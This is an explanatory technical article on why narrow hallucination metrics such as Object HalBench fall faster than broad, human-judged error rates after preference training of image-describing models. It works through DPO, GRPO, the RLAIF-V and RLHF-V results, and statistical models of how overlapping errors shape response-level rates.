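# Why Narrow Error Metrics Improve Faster than Broad Ones after Alignment Training

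## What narrow and broad error metrics are, and what alignment training does

Developers build most AI models in two phases. In pretraining, a network learns to predict text, images or sound from very large collections of them. Alignment training then steers the model toward the behavior developers want, using example answers, preferences between answers, or rewards. This second phase often reduces a model's errors, but in many published results it reduces some kinds far more than others, and the errors that fall most tend to be the easiest to check.

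*RLAIF-V* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) reported that training cut object hallucination by 80.7% and overall hallucination by 33.7% in a model that describes images and answers questions about them. A hallucination is a statement that the model's input or the facts do not support, and an object hallucination names an object that is not in the image. About two-thirds of the faulty answers remained after training, although the narrower figure alone would suggest that only about a fifth did. The difference matters to a blind person who uses such a model to find out what a photograph shows, because a description can name the right objects and still get their positions or number wrong.

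### Metrics and rates

A narrow metric counts one well-defined kind of error, and a program can usually do the counting. Rohrbach, Hendricks and colleagues (2018) built one such metric, CHAIR, in *Object Hallucination in Image Captioning*. Their program finds the words in a caption that refer to any of 80 types of object, and counts each object that people neither labeled in the image nor mentioned in their own captions of it.

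A broad metric counts any error, or judges the output as a whole. It generally needs a more capable judge, meaning the person, model or program that scores the outputs. In *RLHF-V* (Yu, Yao and colleagues, 2023), human annotators marked every hallucinated passage in a model's answers to 146 test items and noted its type. Among the answers of GPT-4V, then OpenAI's leading model for images, 22.6% contained an object error and 45.9% contained an error of some kind. So about half of the faulty answers had no object error, and a perfect object checker would have passed them.

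Metrics can be more or less broad. Counting all the factual errors in a description is broader than counting only the absent objects it mentions, but narrower than judging whether the description is useful.

Metrics also differ in their unit. A mention-level rate is the share of individual mentions or claims that are wrong, and a response-level rate is the share of responses that contain at least one error. In an example from Rohrbach and colleagues, a captioning model described a woman talking on a cell phone while sitting on a bench, but the image had no bench. One of the three objects is wrong, so the caption's mention-level rate is 0.33 and its response-level rate is 1.00.

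The denominator also needs care because benchmarks define it differently. CHAIR divides the number of captions that mention an object absent from the image by the total number of captions. Object HalBench, which Yu and colleagues used for RLHF-V, divides by the number of responses that mention at least one object from the list, so responses that mention none don't count.

The same improvement can reduce the mention-level error rate more than the response-level rate. Suppose ten responses contain ten claims each. Before training, 20 of the 100 claims are false, spread across eight responses. After training, ten are false, spread across six. The mention-level rate has fallen by half, from 20% to 10%, but the response-level rate has fallen by only a quarter, from 80% to 60%, because a response that loses two of its three false claims still counts as faulty. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.4* (2026)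 reports that, on prompts where users had flagged factual errors, the new model's individual claims were 33% less likely to be false than its predecessor's, and its full responses were 18% less likely to contain any error.

All of these percentages are relative reductions, meaning the fall in an error rate divided by its starting value. An absolute reduction is the fall itself, in percentage points. A drop from 50% to 10% and a drop from 5% to 1% are both relative reductions of 80%, but the first is 40 points and the second is 4. A fall of 15 points is a relative reduction of 75% if the rate starts at 20%, and 25% if it starts at 60%. Readers therefore can't work out how many errors remain from a relative reduction unless they also know the starting rate. OpenAI gave no starting rates for the two GPT-5.4 figures. If 60% of the older model's responses to those prompts contained an error, an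 18% reduction leaves about 49%; if 10% did, it leaves about 8%.

### Preference training

Current alignment training usually combines several methods. *WildTrace* (2026), a study of detecting a model's training data, lists supervised fine-tuning, direct preference optimization (DPO) and reinforcement learning as typical. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate well-made answers. The other methods use judgments of answers, and Verma (2026) sorts them by the source of the judgment in *What Broke & Why*, a practitioner's account of failed training runs. In preference tuning, the judgment comes from a learned estimate of what people like, while in reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards it comes from a program, such as a unit test or an exact-match check.

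Preference training uses pairs of outputs in which a labeler (a person or a model) has marked one as better.

1. The model receives a prompt, for instance an image and a request to describe it, and produces several answers. In *RLAIF-V* only the random seed differed between these answers, so that they would resemble each other in style and differ mainly in content.
2. The labeler compares the answers. This can be a person who simply picks one. In *RLAIF-V* it was a second, openly available model with an easier job. A language model split each answer into separate claims and turned each claim into a yes-or-no question, such as whether the clock reads around 11:20. The labeler model answered these questions, and the answer with fewer rejected claims won the comparison.
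3. An optimization step changes the model's parameters so that the preferred answers become more probable and the dispreferred ones less so.

Developers can then repeat the cycle with new answers from the updated model. Yu and colleagues did this for four rounds, with 4,000 prompts in each.

The third step needs a formula that turns comparisons into parameter changes. The one that DPO uses comes from Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*. Training minimizes this quantity:

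$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\big[\log \sigma\big(\beta \log \rho(y_w) - \beta \log \rho(y_l)\big)\big], \qquad \text{where } \rho(y) = \pi_\theta(y\mid x)\,/\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)$$

Here x is the prompt, y_w the preferred answer (w for "win") and y_l the dispreferred one (l for "lose"). D is the collection of such triples, and E is the average over it. The model in training has parameters θ and gives answer y to prompt x with probability π_θ(y | x). The reference model π_ref is a frozen copy, normally of the model at the start of this stage. The ratio ρ(y) therefore measures how much more probable an answer has become since then. The logistic function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The constant β sets how closely training keeps the model to the reference, and a small β lets it drift further.

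At the start of training, the model and the reference are identical, so both ratios equal 1, their logarithms are 0, and σ(0) is 0.5, which gives a loss of 0.693 for every pair. Suppose training then doubles the probability of a preferred answer and halves that of its rival. With β at 0.1, the value in *RLAIF-V*, the term in the inner brackets becomes 0.139, its σ is 0.535, and the loss for this pair falls to 0.626. Each further update raises the probability of the preferred answer and lowers that of the other, weighted by how wrongly the model still ranks the pair. Rafailov and colleagues found that a version without this weighting could make a language model degenerate.

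The formula is a shortcut through an older procedure, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In RLHF, developers first fit a separate reward model r(x, y) to the labelers' choices. They assume that the probability of a labeler preferring answer y₁ to answer y₂ is σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), an assumption known as the Bradley–Terry model. They then train the language model to earn a high reward, minus a penalty of β times its divergence from the reference model. This problem has a known solution: the best model gives each answer a probability proportional to π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/β). Solved for the reward, that becomes

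$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

where Z(x) is a sum over all possible answers, which nobody can compute in practice. But Z depends only on the prompt. The Bradley–Terry model uses only the difference between the rewards of two answers to the same prompt, so Z cancels, and what remains is the expression inside σ in the DPO loss. No separate reward model is necessary.

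The loss includes the labeler's choice of which answer is y_w and which is y_l, but not the reason for that choice. This omission matters for narrow and broad errors. The probability of an answer is a product over all its tokens (words or pieces of words), and the standard loss treats them alike, so it pushes the true and false sentences of a dispreferred answer in the same direction. Yu and colleagues changed this for RLHF-V. Their annotators rewrote only the faulty passages of an answer, and the loss gave those passages extra weight.

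### Reinforcement learning against an automatic reward

When a program can check the result, a score can replace the labeler's comparison. For math problems with definite answers, DeepSeek-AI (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, had the model put its final answer in a set format, and a rule compared that answer with the correct one. For programming problems, the reward came from running the code against test cases. The model also earned a separate reward for a smaller matter, putting its reasoning between the right markers. Similarly, Shin, Ahn and colleagues (2025), in *No Verifiable Reward for Prosody*, trained a Korean speech model on a reward that combined its statistical likelihood with the character error rate, the share of characters that a speech recognizer gets wrong when it transcribes the audio.

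A widely used algorithm for this kind of training is group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which Shao, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *DeepSeekMath*, introduced. For each question the model produces a group of G answers, and each answer receives a reward r_i. The algorithm then computes an advantage for each answer, its reward relative to the rest of the group:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

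Suppose that 4 of 16 answers are correct and receive a reward of 1, while the others receive 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433, so each correct answer has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one has an advantage of −0.58. The update makes the tokens of correct answers more probable and those of wrong answers less probable. It limits the size of each step and penalizes drift from a reference model. If all 16 answers receive the same reward, every advantage is zero and the rewards for that question provide no direction. An older algorithm, proximal policy optimization, estimates the baseline with a second network about as large as the model itself. GRPO uses the group average instead, but it often needs far more samples per prompt, as Lambert (2025) points out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, because an answer's advantage depends entirely on how it compares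 with the others in its group.

GRPO does not require an automatic check, however. *Rufus-Air* (2026), an open training recipe, uses GRPO with a learned reward model to score open-ended quality, where no program can determine the right answer. The update rule and the source of the reward are separate choices, and a gap between narrow and broad metrics could in principle arise under any combination of them.

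### Three candidate explanations

One explanation of the gap is that training against one kind of error may not generalize to others. For example, a model may learn to stop naming dogs that are not in the picture but still miscount the dogs that are there.

The gap could also come from the benchmarks. Two metrics can have different starting error rates, test items, units and judges, so the same improvement can look large on one and modest on the other.

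Training may instead optimize what labelers and programs can verify. They detect some errors more reliably than others, and the model improves where detection is reliable. DeepSeek-AI concedes that dependable rewards are hard to construct for tasks such as writing.

These explanations can be true at the same time. If a labeler recognizes absent objects better than wrong positions, training on its labels would mainly correct errors about objects. That improvement might not generalize to positions, and a benchmark restricted to 80 types of object would make the result look even better.

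## Object errors and all errors in image-describing models

The reductions of 80.7% and 33.7% come from one training run on LLaVA 1.5 7B, an open model from 2023 with about 7 billion parameters. The labeler was LLaVA-NeXT 34B, a larger and newer open model from the same family. Yu and colleagues wanted to know whether open models could give feedback good enough to replace human labelers and commercial models such as GPT-4V. They measured the two reductions on different tests, with different questions and judges.

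### The training

The prompts came from seven datasets, which include everyday photographs, film stills, landmarks and questions about text in images. Yu and colleagues added requests for long descriptions. Each of the four rounds involved sampling answers, splitting them into claims and checking every claim with a yes-or-no question. LLaVA-NeXT assigned probabilities to "yes" and "no" for each question, and a claim counted as rejected if "no" was more probable.

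The scoring rule did not single out objects. An invented dog and a misread clock counted equally against an answer, though the labeler may not have recognized both errors equally well. Counting rejected claims favors short answers, which contain fewer claims that could be wrong. Yu and colleagues therefore dropped pairs with a very short preferred answer until the preferred and dispreferred answers differed in length by less than one word on average. They kept at most two pairs per prompt and trained on them with DPO. On eight A100 GPUs, collecting the feedback took 48 hours and training took six.

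### The four tests

Object HalBench, the narrow test, uses 300 photographs from COCO, a public image collection with labels for 80 types of object. It uses eight differently worded requests for a detailed description. ChatGPT lists the objects that a description mentions, and a program compares them with the labels. COCO also supplied some of the training prompts, so the test is fairly similar to the model's training.

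MMHal-Bench has 96 images from another collection, OpenImages, each with its own question. The questions fall into eight categories, such as counting, attributes and spatial relations, and most need only a few words to answer. GPT-4 judges the answers without seeing the image, by comparing them with a human answer and a list of objects. Yu and colleagues found this judge unreliable in their earlier RLHF-V study and had people mark the answers instead. They went back to GPT-4 for RLAIF-V, so the two studies' MMHal-Bench rates are not comparable.

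MHumanEval is the broadest of the four. It combines 50 items from Object HalBench with the 96 from MMHal-Bench, and people check the model's responses for hallucinations of any kind.

AMBER has more than 15,000 items in two parts, and studies often use only one part. In the first, the model describes 1,004 images, and a program compares the nouns in each description with the objects that annotators listed. This part gives a mention-level rate (called CHAIR, like the older metric), the share of listed objects that the description covers, and the share of descriptions with at least one hallucination (called Hal). The second part has yes-or-no questions about the existence, attributes and relations of objects. Yu and colleagues used this part for RLAIF-V.

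### Results before and after training

The table gives error rates in percent. The AMBER rate is the share of wrong answers, or 100 minus the published accuracy. The 12B model is OmniLMM, which Yu and colleagues trained on its own feedback to test whether the method works when no stronger labeler exists.

| Test | 7B before | 7B after | Relative reduction | 12B before | 12B after | Relative reduction |
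|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object HalBench, responses | 54.5 | 10.5 | 80.7% | 19.4 | 4.5 | 76.8% |
| Object HalBench, mentions | 27.8 | 5.2 | 81.3% | 10.9 | 2.9 | 73.4% |
| MHumanEval, any error | 67.1 | 44.5 | 33.7% | 52.7 | 35.6 | 32.4% |
| MMHal-Bench, any error | 63.5 | 32.3 | 49.1% | 36.5 | 32.3 | 11.5% |
| AMBER, yes-or-no questions | 26.5 | 23.2 | 12.5% | 13.5 | 12.0 | 11.1% |

On MHumanEval, the 7B model gave 98 faulty answers out of 146 before training and 65 after, a reduction of 33.7%. That figure is rough because, with a sample of this size, the final rate has a margin of error of about eight percentage points either way. But chance can't explain the whole gap between 33.7% and 80.7%, since an 80.7% reduction would have left only about 19 faulty answers.

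Improvements on the other tests don't consistently follow the order from narrow to broad. MMHal-Bench covers errors of any kind, yet the 7B model improved more on it than on MHumanEval, while the 12B model improved much less. AMBER's yes-or-no questions are the easiest to check, because a program only has to read one word, but they show some of the smallest improvements. Ease of checking alone therefore doesn't predict where a model will improve most.

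For the 12B model, which metric improved more depends on whether reductions are measured in relative or absolute terms. Its object error rate fell by 14.9 percentage points and its overall error rate by 17.1, but the object error rate started much lower and so fell by a larger proportion. For the 7B model, the object error rate fell more in both relative and absolute terms, dropping 44.0 points compared with 22.6 for the overall rate.

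Yu and colleagues then added a step that requires no further training. The trained 7B model produced 32 answers to each prompt and kept the one that scored highest under the reward implied by its own DPO training. Its object error rate fell again, from 10.5% to 6.8%, which was proportionally more than the fall in its overall rate, from 44.5% to 39.7%. The 12B model chose among 16 answers, and only its overall rate fell, from 35.6% to 29.5%, while its object rate stayed at 4.5%.

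An earlier version of the paper has different headline figures, 82.9% and 42.1%. The 82.9% is a fall in the mention-level rate, from 25.2% to 4.3%, whereas the later 80.7% is a fall in the response-level rate. The 42.1% is again from MHumanEval, where the rate fell from 65.1% to 37.7%. The scores of the untrained models also changed between versions. Yu and colleagues first reported an object error rate of 12.2% for OmniLMM, and later 19.4%. This seven-point difference before any training suggests that the results depend a good deal on how the test is run or scored.

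An independent test supports the large fall in object errors. In *Say Less, Hallucinate Less?*, Lee (2026) ran the published RLAIF-V 7B model on 500 COCO images. Lee counted each type of object once per description and found that the share of absent objects fell from 26.4% to 7.4%, a 72% reduction. On AMBER's descriptions, the mention-level rate fell from 7.5% to 3.0%, a 59% reduction. The trained model also named fewer of the objects that were present (discussed in a later section). Lee's hallucination tests covered only objects, so they don't check the 33.7%.

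### People and programs count object errors differently

RLHF-V allows a comparison between types of error because its annotators recorded the type of each error on MHumanEval. To save money, the RLAIF-V annotators recorded only whether an answer contained an error. RLHF-V trained Muffin, an open model with 13 billion parameters, on 1,400 answers that people had corrected.

| Errors in RLHF-V's evaluation | Before | After | Relative reduction |
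|---|---|---|---|
| Objects, automatic check (Object HalBench) | 50.5% | 12.2% | 75.8% |
| Objects, marked by people (MHumanEval) | 33.6% | 21.9% | 34.8% |
| Positions, marked by people | 16.4% | 7.5% | 54.3% |
| Numbers, marked by people | 26.0% | 14.4% | 44.6% |
| Any error, marked by people | 74.7% | 55.5% | 25.7% |

The first and last rows show the familiar gap, a reduction of 75.8% against 25.7%. But when the same people marked the same 146 answers, object errors fell by only 34.8%. Most of the gap therefore comes from the difference between the automatic test and the human one, not from the difference between objects and other kinds of error. Object errors even fell by a smaller percentage than position and number errors, although the counts are small. Answers with a wrong position, for example, fell from 24 to 11.

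The RLHF-V abstract gives 34.8% as the reduction in the model's hallucination rate, but that figure covers only the object errors that people marked.

The human test shows a smaller improvement than Object HalBench even on long descriptions, according to a rough calculation from the published rates. The calculation sets aside the short questions that make up two-thirds of the human test, because Object HalBench asks only for long descriptions. These short questions are the 96 items of MMHal-Bench, which people also judged in this study. They found 66 faulty answers before training and 50 after. If the same marks went into both scores, 43 of the human test's 50 long descriptions of COCO photographs contained an error before training and 31 did afterwards. That is a reduction of 28%, far less than the fall in the automatic object rate. After training, about 62% of these descriptions still contained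 an error, against 12% that failed the object check.

### Other trained models

Fu, Huangfu and colleagues (2025), in *CHiP*, found an even wider gap with a different method. CHiP extends DPO by giving extra weight to the passages where the preferred and dispreferred answers differ, and by adding pairs of images. The pairs train the model to give a good answer a higher probability with the original image than with a noisy copy. Fu and colleagues trained the 7B LLaVA-1.6 (also called LLaVA-NeXT) and a version of Muffin, and compared CHiP with plain DPO.

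RLAIF-V's table of results includes three older methods. HA-DPO and POVID both start from LLaVA 1.5 7B and create their dispreferred answers by inserting hallucinations into text. POVID also distorts the images. Silkie starts from Qwen-VL-Chat and learns from GPT-4V's preferences.

| Method and base model | Object HalBench, responses | Broad test |
|---|---|---|
| CHiP, LLaVA-1.6 7B | 14.1 to 4.9 (−65%) | MMHal-Bench: 42.7 to 39.6 (−7%) |
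| Plain DPO, LLaVA-1.6 7B | 14.1 to 11.0 (−22%) | MMHal-Bench: 42.7 to 43.8 (+3%) |
| CHiP, Muffin 13B | 21.5 to 6.2 (−71%) | MMHal-Bench: 60.4 to 49.0 (−19%) |
| Plain DPO, Muffin 13B | 21.5 to 13.1 (−39%) | MMHal-Bench: 60.4 to 52.1 (−14%) |
| Silkie, Qwen-VL-Chat | 40.4 to 27.1 (−33%) | MHumanEval: 61.0 to 54.1 (−11%) |
| HA-DPO, LLaVA 1.5 7B | 54.5 to 39.9 (−27%) | MHumanEval: 67.1 to 53.4 (−20%) |
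| POVID, LLaVA 1.5 7B | 54.5 to 48.1 (−12%) | MHumanEval: 67.1 to 67.8 (+1%) |

The object rate fell by a larger share than the overall rate in every row, but some of the changes in the overall rate are tiny. On MMHal-Bench, CHiP removed three of LLaVA-1.6's 41 faulty answers, and plain DPO added one. HA-DPO came closest to improving both rates equally. Its overall rate was about the same as Silkie's (53.4% against 54.1%), but its object rate was much higher.

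HSA-DPO is a more ambiguous case, although its published figures look like a clear repetition of the pattern. Xiao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Mitigating Hallucination in Large Vision Language Models*, had GPT-4 and GPT-4V examine answers sentence by sentence. For each hallucination the two models noted the type and a severity from 1 (a minor detail) to 3 (a fabrication that changes the scene). Xiao and colleagues trained a detector on these notes. Whenever the detector found errors in an answer, another model rewrote it, and the rewritten answer became the preferred one of the pair. The loss is that of DPO with one addition:

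$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{HSA-DPO}} = -\log \sigma\big(\beta \log \rho(y_w) - \beta\, S \log \rho(y_l)\big)$$

Here S is the average severity over all sentences of the dispreferred answer, with correct sentences counted as 0. In a ten-sentence answer, one invented object with a severity of 3 gives S = 0.3, while one wrong color with a severity of 1 gives S = 0.1, so the invented object has three times the weight. Xiao and colleagues wanted invented objects to weigh more because they consider them worse than wrong colors.

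The HSA-DPO paper reports that the method reduced hallucinations by 76.3% on Object HalBench and by 36.1% on AMBER. Its results table implies larger reductions. The Object HalBench rate fell from 46.3% to 5.3%, a reduction of 88.6%, and AMBER's Hal rate fell from 36.4% to 13.4%, a reduction of 63.2%. Both sets of figures show a greater improvement on Object HalBench, but the gap is 40.2 percentage points in the reported reductions and 25.4 in those calculated from the table.

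A more basic problem with the comparison is that AMBER's Hal rate also checks only objects, so both figures measure object errors, using different lists of objects. AMBER's yes-or-no questions provide better evidence, because Xiao and colleagues broke the results down by type. The trained model improved more on existence and number, and only a little on actions and relations. They suggest two reasons: the training pairs contained few errors about relations, and such errors are harder to correct. The severity weighting explains little of the difference between the two tests, since plain DPO on the same pairs gave similar results, 6.7% and 15.5%.

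A later study with the same data found no gap between these two tests. Alqahtani, Alharthi and Behzad (2026), in *Beyond Seeing*, trained LLaVA 1.5 7B on the 8,386 pairs that the HSA-DPO team had released. With the HSA-DPO loss, the response-level rate on Object HalBench fell from 53.0% to 38.0% and AMBER's Hal rate fell from 35.9% to 25.1%, reductions of 28% and 30%. Their model may have improved much less than the original HSA-DPO model because they trained only a small set of added parameters and made a single pass through the data.

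Alqahtani and colleagues also used POPE, a test in which the model says whether a given object is in the image. POPE is as narrow and as easy to check as any test here, but the model's F1 score, which balances false alarms against misses, fell slightly after training, from 84.2 to 83.9. The trained model wrongly said "yes" a little less often but missed more objects. The researchers ran each version of the training once, so these small differences may be noise, but the 28% improvement clearly did not extend to POPE.

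### The same gap without preference training

The gap also appears without preference training, so these comparisons do not by themselves suggest that preference training causes it. The clearest case is LLaVA-NeXT 34B, the labeler for RLAIF-V, which Yu and colleagues list among the models trained without feedback data. Its object error rate is 12.6% and its overall error rate is 53.4%, which are 77% and 20% lower than the rates for LLaVA 1.5 7B. This gap is at least as wide as the one that RLAIF-V produced.

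| Model | Feedback data | Object HalBench, responses | MHumanEval, any error |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA 1.5 7B | none | 54.5% | 67.1% |
| LLaVA-NeXT 34B | none | 12.6% (−77%) | 53.4% (−20%) |
| LLaVA 1.5 7B with RLAIF-V | from LLaVA-NeXT 34B | 10.5% (−81%) | 44.5% (−34%) |

Preference training looks rather good in this comparison. The small trained model had about the same object error rate as the large untrained one but gave fewer faulty answers on MHumanEval (65 versus 78).

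LLaVA-NeXT 34B has almost five times as many parameters as LLaVA 1.5 7B, uses a different base language model, and was trained on different data. Any of these differences could have reduced object errors in particular, so comparing the two models does not isolate a single cause.

Fu and colleagues measured an object error rate of 14.1% for the 7-billion-parameter version of LLaVA-1.6 before any preference training, so size alone is not the explanation. But on AMBER, 48.6% of the same model's descriptions contained an object error, against 36.4% for LLaVA 1.5. The newer model also named more of the objects that were present. The two automatic object tests give conflicting results on whether the newer generation makes fewer object errors.

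Some methods change only how the model chooses its next word, not its size or training. VCD compares the model's predictions for the original image with those for a distorted copy to suppress words that don't depend on the image. On LLaVA 1.5 7B, it reduced the object error rate from 54.5% to 48.8% and left the overall rate unchanged at 67.1%. OPERA, which penalizes some candidate words during generation, reduced the object error rate by 17% and the overall rate by 6%. These effects are small, but both methods reduced the object error rate more than the overall rate, and here the base model is the same.

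RLHF-V offers another comparison with a fixed base model. Before its preference stage, Yu and colleagues gave Muffin ordinary supervised training on VQAv2, a large set of questions about images with short human answers. Fu and colleagues later started from a version of Muffin with this training and measured an object error rate of 21.5%, against 50.5% for the original. If the preference stage began from that version, about three-quarters of RLHF-V's improvement on Object HalBench came before any preference training, though the exact proportion is uncertain because two groups made the measurements. People, however, marked object errors about as often after the supervised training (34.3% of answers) as before it (33.6%), while the share of answers with any error fell from 74.7% to 65.1%.

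Object errors can also rise faster than the overall error rate. Yu and colleagues trained the RLHF-V model on 1,200 long descriptions written by GPT-4V. The model learned to mention 1.8 times as many objects, many of which it could not recognize reliably. The share of answers with object errors more than doubled, from 21.9% to 45.2%, while the share with any error rose by about a third, from 55.5% to 75.3%. Here people judged the same answers for both rates, so a change of test or judge can't explain the difference.

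### Newer models

The base models in these studies are old. LLaVA 1.5 dates from 2023 and LLaVA-NeXT from January 2024, but researchers still use LLaVA 1.5 as their standard subject. Lee and Alqahtani et al. both used its 7B version in November 2026, and *Aligning with Your Own Voice* (2026), another study of preference training, used the 7B and 13B versions. *Clearer Sight, Fewer Lies* (2026) also covers a newer model, Qwen2.5-VL, and reports that preference training improved that model's results on Object HalBench, AMBER and MMHal-Bench.

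The strongest commercial model in the RLAIF-V comparison is GPT-4V, also from 2023, with an object error rate of 13.6% and an overall rate of 45.9%. People have to mark a new model's answers to score it on MHumanEval, which takes much longer than scoring it on Object HalBench. The published gaps therefore describe models from 2023 and 2024 and may not hold for current ones.

Yu and colleagues regarded common object errors as mostly solved when they wrote the RLAIF-V paper, and they built a broader test, RefoMB, with 360 open-ended tasks on 120 images. GPT-4 compares each answer with GPT-4V's, using a long, human-checked description of the image. On the 99 development tasks, RLAIF-V training raised the 7B model's win rate on trustworthiness from 36.9% to 47.2%. A model that rarely names absent objects has little left to gain on Object HalBench, so its further progress can show only on broader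 tests, as it did when the 12B model chose among 16 of its own answers.

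## How an overall error rate responds when one kind of error falls

An image description that mentions a dog that isn't there may also miscount the people. If training removes the mention of the dog, the description still contains an error, so the share of responses with at least one error stays the same. An overall error rate can therefore fall much less than the rate for one kind of error, even if training worked as intended. The difference depends on how common the other errors are and how often they occur in the same responses.

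### Several kinds of error in one response

Suppose a response can contain k kinds of error, and kind i occurs in a share p_i of responses. If the kinds are independent, a response with one kind of error is no more likely than any other to contain a second kind. The chance of avoiding all of them is then the product of the chances of avoiding each, and the any-error rate is whatever remains:

$$P(\text{any}) = 1 - \prod_{i=1}^{k} (1 - p_i)$$

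If ten kinds of error each occur independently in 10% of responses, 65.1% of responses contain at least one error. Eliminating one kind lowers that to 61.3%. The narrow error rate for that kind falls by 100%, while the overall rate falls by about 6%.

To follow a single kind of error, it helps to combine all the others into one rate, q. If the rate of the chosen kind falls from p to p′ and the others stay the same, the overall rate falls by

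$$\Delta P = (p - p')(1 - q)$$

The factor 1 − q appears because removing the chosen kind of error makes a response error-free only if it had no other error. For the same reason, the overall rate can't fall below q even if the chosen kind disappears entirely.

Real errors are rarely independent, since a crowded or blurry photograph can cause several mistakes at once. Two extreme cases set the limits on how much the overall rate can fall. If object errors never occur in the same response as other errors, every response that loses its object error becomes error-free, and the overall rate falls by as many percentage points as the object rate. If every response with an object error also contains another error, none becomes error-free and the overall rate doesn't change. Both limits assume that no response gains a new error.

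### The ceiling in image-describing models

RLAIF-V's published rates come from different tests, so using them in this formula requires treating them as if they measured the same responses. The table is therefore hypothetical. It starts from the rates Yu and colleagues measured before training, lowers the object rate to its value after training (from 54.5% to 10.5% for the 7B model and from 19.4% to 4.5% for the 12B model), and holds all other errors fixed.

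| Overlap between object errors and other errors | 7B: overall rate after training | 12B: overall rate after training |
|---|---|---|
| None | 23.1% | 37.8% |
| Independent | 35.3% | 44.0% |
| Full | 67.1% | 52.7% |
| Observed | 44.5% | 35.6% |

Before training, 32.9% of the 7B model's responses had no error and 45.5% had no object error. If object errors are independent of other errors, the share of responses without any other error was 0.329 / 0.455, or 72.3%. After training, 89.5% had no object error. If the share without other errors stayed at 72.3%, then 0.895 × 0.723, or 64.7%, of responses would have no error and 35.3% would have at least one.

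The observed 44.5% lies between the values for independence and full overlap. It would fit a training run that changed only object errors, if about half of the responses that lost their object errors still had another error. A gap as wide as 80.7% versus 33.7% therefore doesn't prove that training neglected other errors or made them worse.

The two published rates are compatible with other errors becoming much more common, staying the same or becoming much rarer, depending on how often the two kinds of error occur in the same response. If they never overlapped, other errors rose from 12.6% of responses to 34.0%. If they overlapped fully, other errors fell from 67.1% to 44.5% or less.

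The 12B model's overall rate fell slightly below the best case in the table, so fewer object errors alone would not explain its improvement. But that difference is only about three of the 146 answers. The difference from the independent case is eight points, about the size of the sampling error.

The earlier RLHF-V study allows a better test because the same people marked object errors and all errors in the same answers. The overall error rate fell by 19.2 points. The fall in object errors could account for at most 11.7 of those points, if no answer contained both an object error and another kind, and accounts for 4.5 if the two occurred independently. Most of the improvement probably came from other kinds of error, which is consistent with the falls in position and number errors that the annotators recorded.

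### From faulty responses to errors per response

A response-level error rate also hides progress within responses, because a response with fewer errors than before still counts as faulty if any remain. The more errors a typical response contains, the more progress the rate hides.

A simple model can estimate the hidden part. If errors fall at random across responses, with an average of λ per response, the number in any one response follows a Poisson distribution, and a share e^(−λ) of responses contains none. The response-level rate p is then 1 − e^(−λ), and solving for λ gives

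$$\lambda = -\ln(1-p)$$

Suppose responses contain an average of 0.2 object errors and 2 errors in total, and training halves every kind of error. The share of responses with an object error falls from 18.1% to 9.5%, a relative reduction of 47%. The share with any error falls from 86.5% to 63.2%, a relative reduction of 27%. Because training halved object errors and other errors alike, the gap comes entirely from the broad metric's higher starting rate.

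The next table applies the conversion to the measured rates. The RLHF-V rows use the errors that people marked.

| Errors | Estimated errors per response | Reduction in faulty responses | Reduction in errors per response |
|---|---|---|---|
| RLAIF-V 7B, objects | 0.79 to 0.11 | 80.7% | 86% |
| RLAIF-V 7B, all | 1.11 to 0.59 | 33.7% | 47% |
| RLAIF-V 12B, objects | 0.22 to 0.05 | 76.8% | 79% |
| RLAIF-V 12B, all | 0.75 to 0.44 | 32.4% | 41% |
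| RLHF-V, objects | 0.41 to 0.25 | 34.8% | 40% |
| RLHF-V, all | 1.37 to 0.81 | 25.7% | 41% |

For the 7B model, the conversion narrows the gap between the two reductions from 47 percentage points to 39, so most of the gap remains. In RLHF-V, where both rates come from the same marked answers, the gap disappears. The estimated number of object errors fell by 40% and the number of all errors by 41%. This result is rough because it is based on 146 answers.

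The Poisson model probably underestimates the hidden progress, because errors tend to cluster in difficult responses. If the expected number of errors varies between responses according to an exponential distribution, the estimate of λ becomes p / (1 − p). For RLAIF-V's 7B model, object errors then fall by 90% and all errors by 61%, which narrows the gap to about 30 points. Nobody has published the counts of errors per response needed to tell which model fits better.

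### Elements and whole prompts in image generation

Image generation provides a cleaner example because the narrow and broad scores can come from the same judgments of the same images. In *GenEval 2*, Kamath, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested eight text-to-image models on 800 prompts. Each prompt combines three to ten elements, with 100 prompts for each number of elements. An element is an object, a number, a relation between objects, or an attribute such as a color. "Three pink pigs" has three elements, and "three pink pigs jumping over a sheep" has five. People checked each element separately for half of the benchmark, and a prompt counted as correct only if all its elements were right.

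Alibaba's Qwen-Image model had the best scores, at 85.3% of elements and 35.8% of whole prompts. Both came from the version of the test in which GPT-4o first expanded each prompt with more detail.

If each element independently has an 85.3% chance of being right, a prompt with k elements succeeds with probability 0.853^k. That is 62% for three elements and 20% for ten. The average over all eight lengths is 38%, slightly above the observed 35.8%. A model that gets about one element in seven wrong will fail most of these prompts, even if it has no special difficulty combining elements.

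Kamath and colleagues also give Qwen-Image's results for each prompt length, but without the expanded prompts. Without them, the model got 82.0% of elements right, so these results should be compared with 0.82^k.

| Elements in the prompt | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts fully correct | 58% | 46% | 40% | 34% | 10% | 20% | 4% | 2% | 26.8% |
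| Expected from 0.82^k | 55% | 45% | 37% | 30% | 25% | 20% | 17% | 14% | 30.5% |

The formula fits well for prompts of up to six elements but mostly overestimates for longer ones. The percentages move in steps of two, which suggests about 50 images for each length, so some of the irregularity is chance. Longer prompts also include elements that are harder for the model. Each prompt contains at most three different objects with one attribute apiece, so any prompt with more than six elements must include numbers or relations. The model got 99.1% of objects and 85.6% of attributes right, but only 70.3% of numbers, 60.2% of positions and 71.1% of actions such as chasing or jumping over something.

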